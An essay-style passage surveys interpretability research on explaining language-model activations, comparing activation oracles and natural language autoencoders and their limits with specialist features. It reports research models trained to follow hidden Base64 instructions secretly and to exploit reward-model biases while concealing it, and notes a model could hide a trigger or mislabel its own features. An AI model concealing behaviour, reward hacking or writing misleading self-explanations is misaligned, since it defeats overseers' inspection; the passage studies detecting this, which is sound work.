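Karvonen and colleagues built explainers, called activation oracles, that answer any question about a subject's activations. One of their experiments comes close to testing the second premise, because the subject had been trained on facts that the explainer had not. They invented 100 people, gave each a random home country, favourite food, favourite sport and so on, and fine-tuned subject models on texts about them. The oracles were copies of the original models, without this fine-tuning. The subject was given only "My name is" and a name, and the oracle had to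 infer the person's favourite food or sport from the subject's activations.

Oracles for the open models answered correctly about 14% of the time, compared with 5% for untrained copies. The oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 answered correctly 35% of the time. An explainer can therefore sometimes name something it has not learned, provided it has learned the words. For example, an oracle that has learned nothing about Ahmed Hassan can still identify "cricket" in the activations, but it would have more difficulty without a concept of cricket.

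The low scores may partly reflect the subject models. They answered more than 80% of open questions about the people correctly, but only about 55% of yes-or-no questions, which suggests they had not learned the facts firmly. Karvonen and colleagues also warn that oracles often guess wrongly without expressing doubt. A general reviewer would find it hard to spot such a wrong guess about a specialist feature.

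Another experiment with Base64 used a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to follow instructions hidden in Base64 without revealing them. An oracle identified the hidden instruction 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. The model has to decode an instruction before it can follow it, so an explainer that doesn't know Base64 may still be able to read the decoded meaning from the activations. However, this oracle received activations from the whole prompt, including the encoded string, and it was a copy of a model that may know Base64 well. It might have recovered the string and decoded some of it itself.

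Activation oracles have not yet proved good at labelling features. Karvonen and colleagues tried adding their 45,000 filtered feature labels to the training data, but got mixed results and left them out.

### Accurate themes and invented details

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train an explainer mostly without reference labels. They make two copies of the subject model. The first turns an activation into a few short paragraphs of text, and the second tries to reconstruct the activation from the text alone. They first train the copies on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, then train them together to make the reconstruction more accurate. The finished systems accounted for 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations. In principle, this training rewards an explainer for describing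 whatever is in the activation, even if no earlier labeller knew about it.

The explanations do contain specialist material, such as the name of the Joseon dynasty for some text about Korean history. The explainer also invented details, at a rate that stayed roughly constant during training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that statements about a text's general theme were right more often than statements about names, quotations and other specifics. For a question from GPQA, a benchmark of graduate-level science questions, one explanation suggested an Indian chemistry exam from 2023 as the source. Experts wrote GPQA's questions for the benchmark, so the exam is almost certainly invented.

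This pattern is a bigger problem for specialist features, because the value of their labels lies in the details. A label that gets only the general theme right, such as "chemistry", may be good enough for an everyday feature. Two signs can help a reviewer decide which details to trust. True statements were more likely to recur in the explanations for neighbouring tokens, and deleting them usually damaged the reconstruction more, but neither sign was reliable for individual statements.

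Judging the details also takes knowledge. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5 to check them. One statement they give as an example of a false one is that a text mentions the "Joseon Wangjo Sillok", the Korean title of the *Annals of the Joseon Dynasty*. A passage printed elsewhere in the paper mentions this work by its English title. If the statement was about that passage, the explainer had named the right work, and the checker did not recognise a title that a Korean historian would have known.

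### A model explaining itself

Using a model to explain itself removes the knowledge gap between explainer and subject. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give an example. Their subject was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained on documents about an invented Oxford paper. The paper described 52 supposed biases of reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. Further training taught the subject to exploit many of these biases, for instance by adding chocolate to recipes, and to conceal this. The explainer began as a copy of the subject, and its explanations sometimes named the Oxford paper, although the text used to train it as an explainer did not mention the paper.

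An outside explainer could have noticed the chocolate but could not have named a paper it had never seen. Sparse autoencoders trained on general text did not help much either. They had features for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea of reward-model bias, so an explainer had no such feature to label.

The explainer might have recalled the paper from its own training without finding it in the activations. An explainer for a later layer mentioned particular biases but not reward models, which counts against this because it presumably started with the same knowledge. A more direct check would be to give the first explainer activations from an ordinary Claude Haiku 3.5. If it still named the Oxford study, the answer would be coming from its training.

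The drawback of self-explanation is that the explainer shares the subject's blind spots. A model that has trouble noticing a shared last letter would have the same trouble when labelling its own features. If a model confused two enzymes, its explainer would call one by the other's name. The copy that reconstructs activations could still recover the right activation from that name, even though the label would mislead a biochemist.

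A model may also be unable to put some of its computations into words. For example, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that a model with a hidden trigger for some behaviour might be unable to describe the trigger, even when other methods can detect it. And a deceptive model could write misleading labels for its own features.

These problems are a reason to have a separate model, even a weaker one, check the labels. Checking a specialist label can be much easier than writing it. A weaker model might never detect that a set of proofs depends on the axiom of choice, but once a label names the axiom, the model can look it up and check each proof for it.
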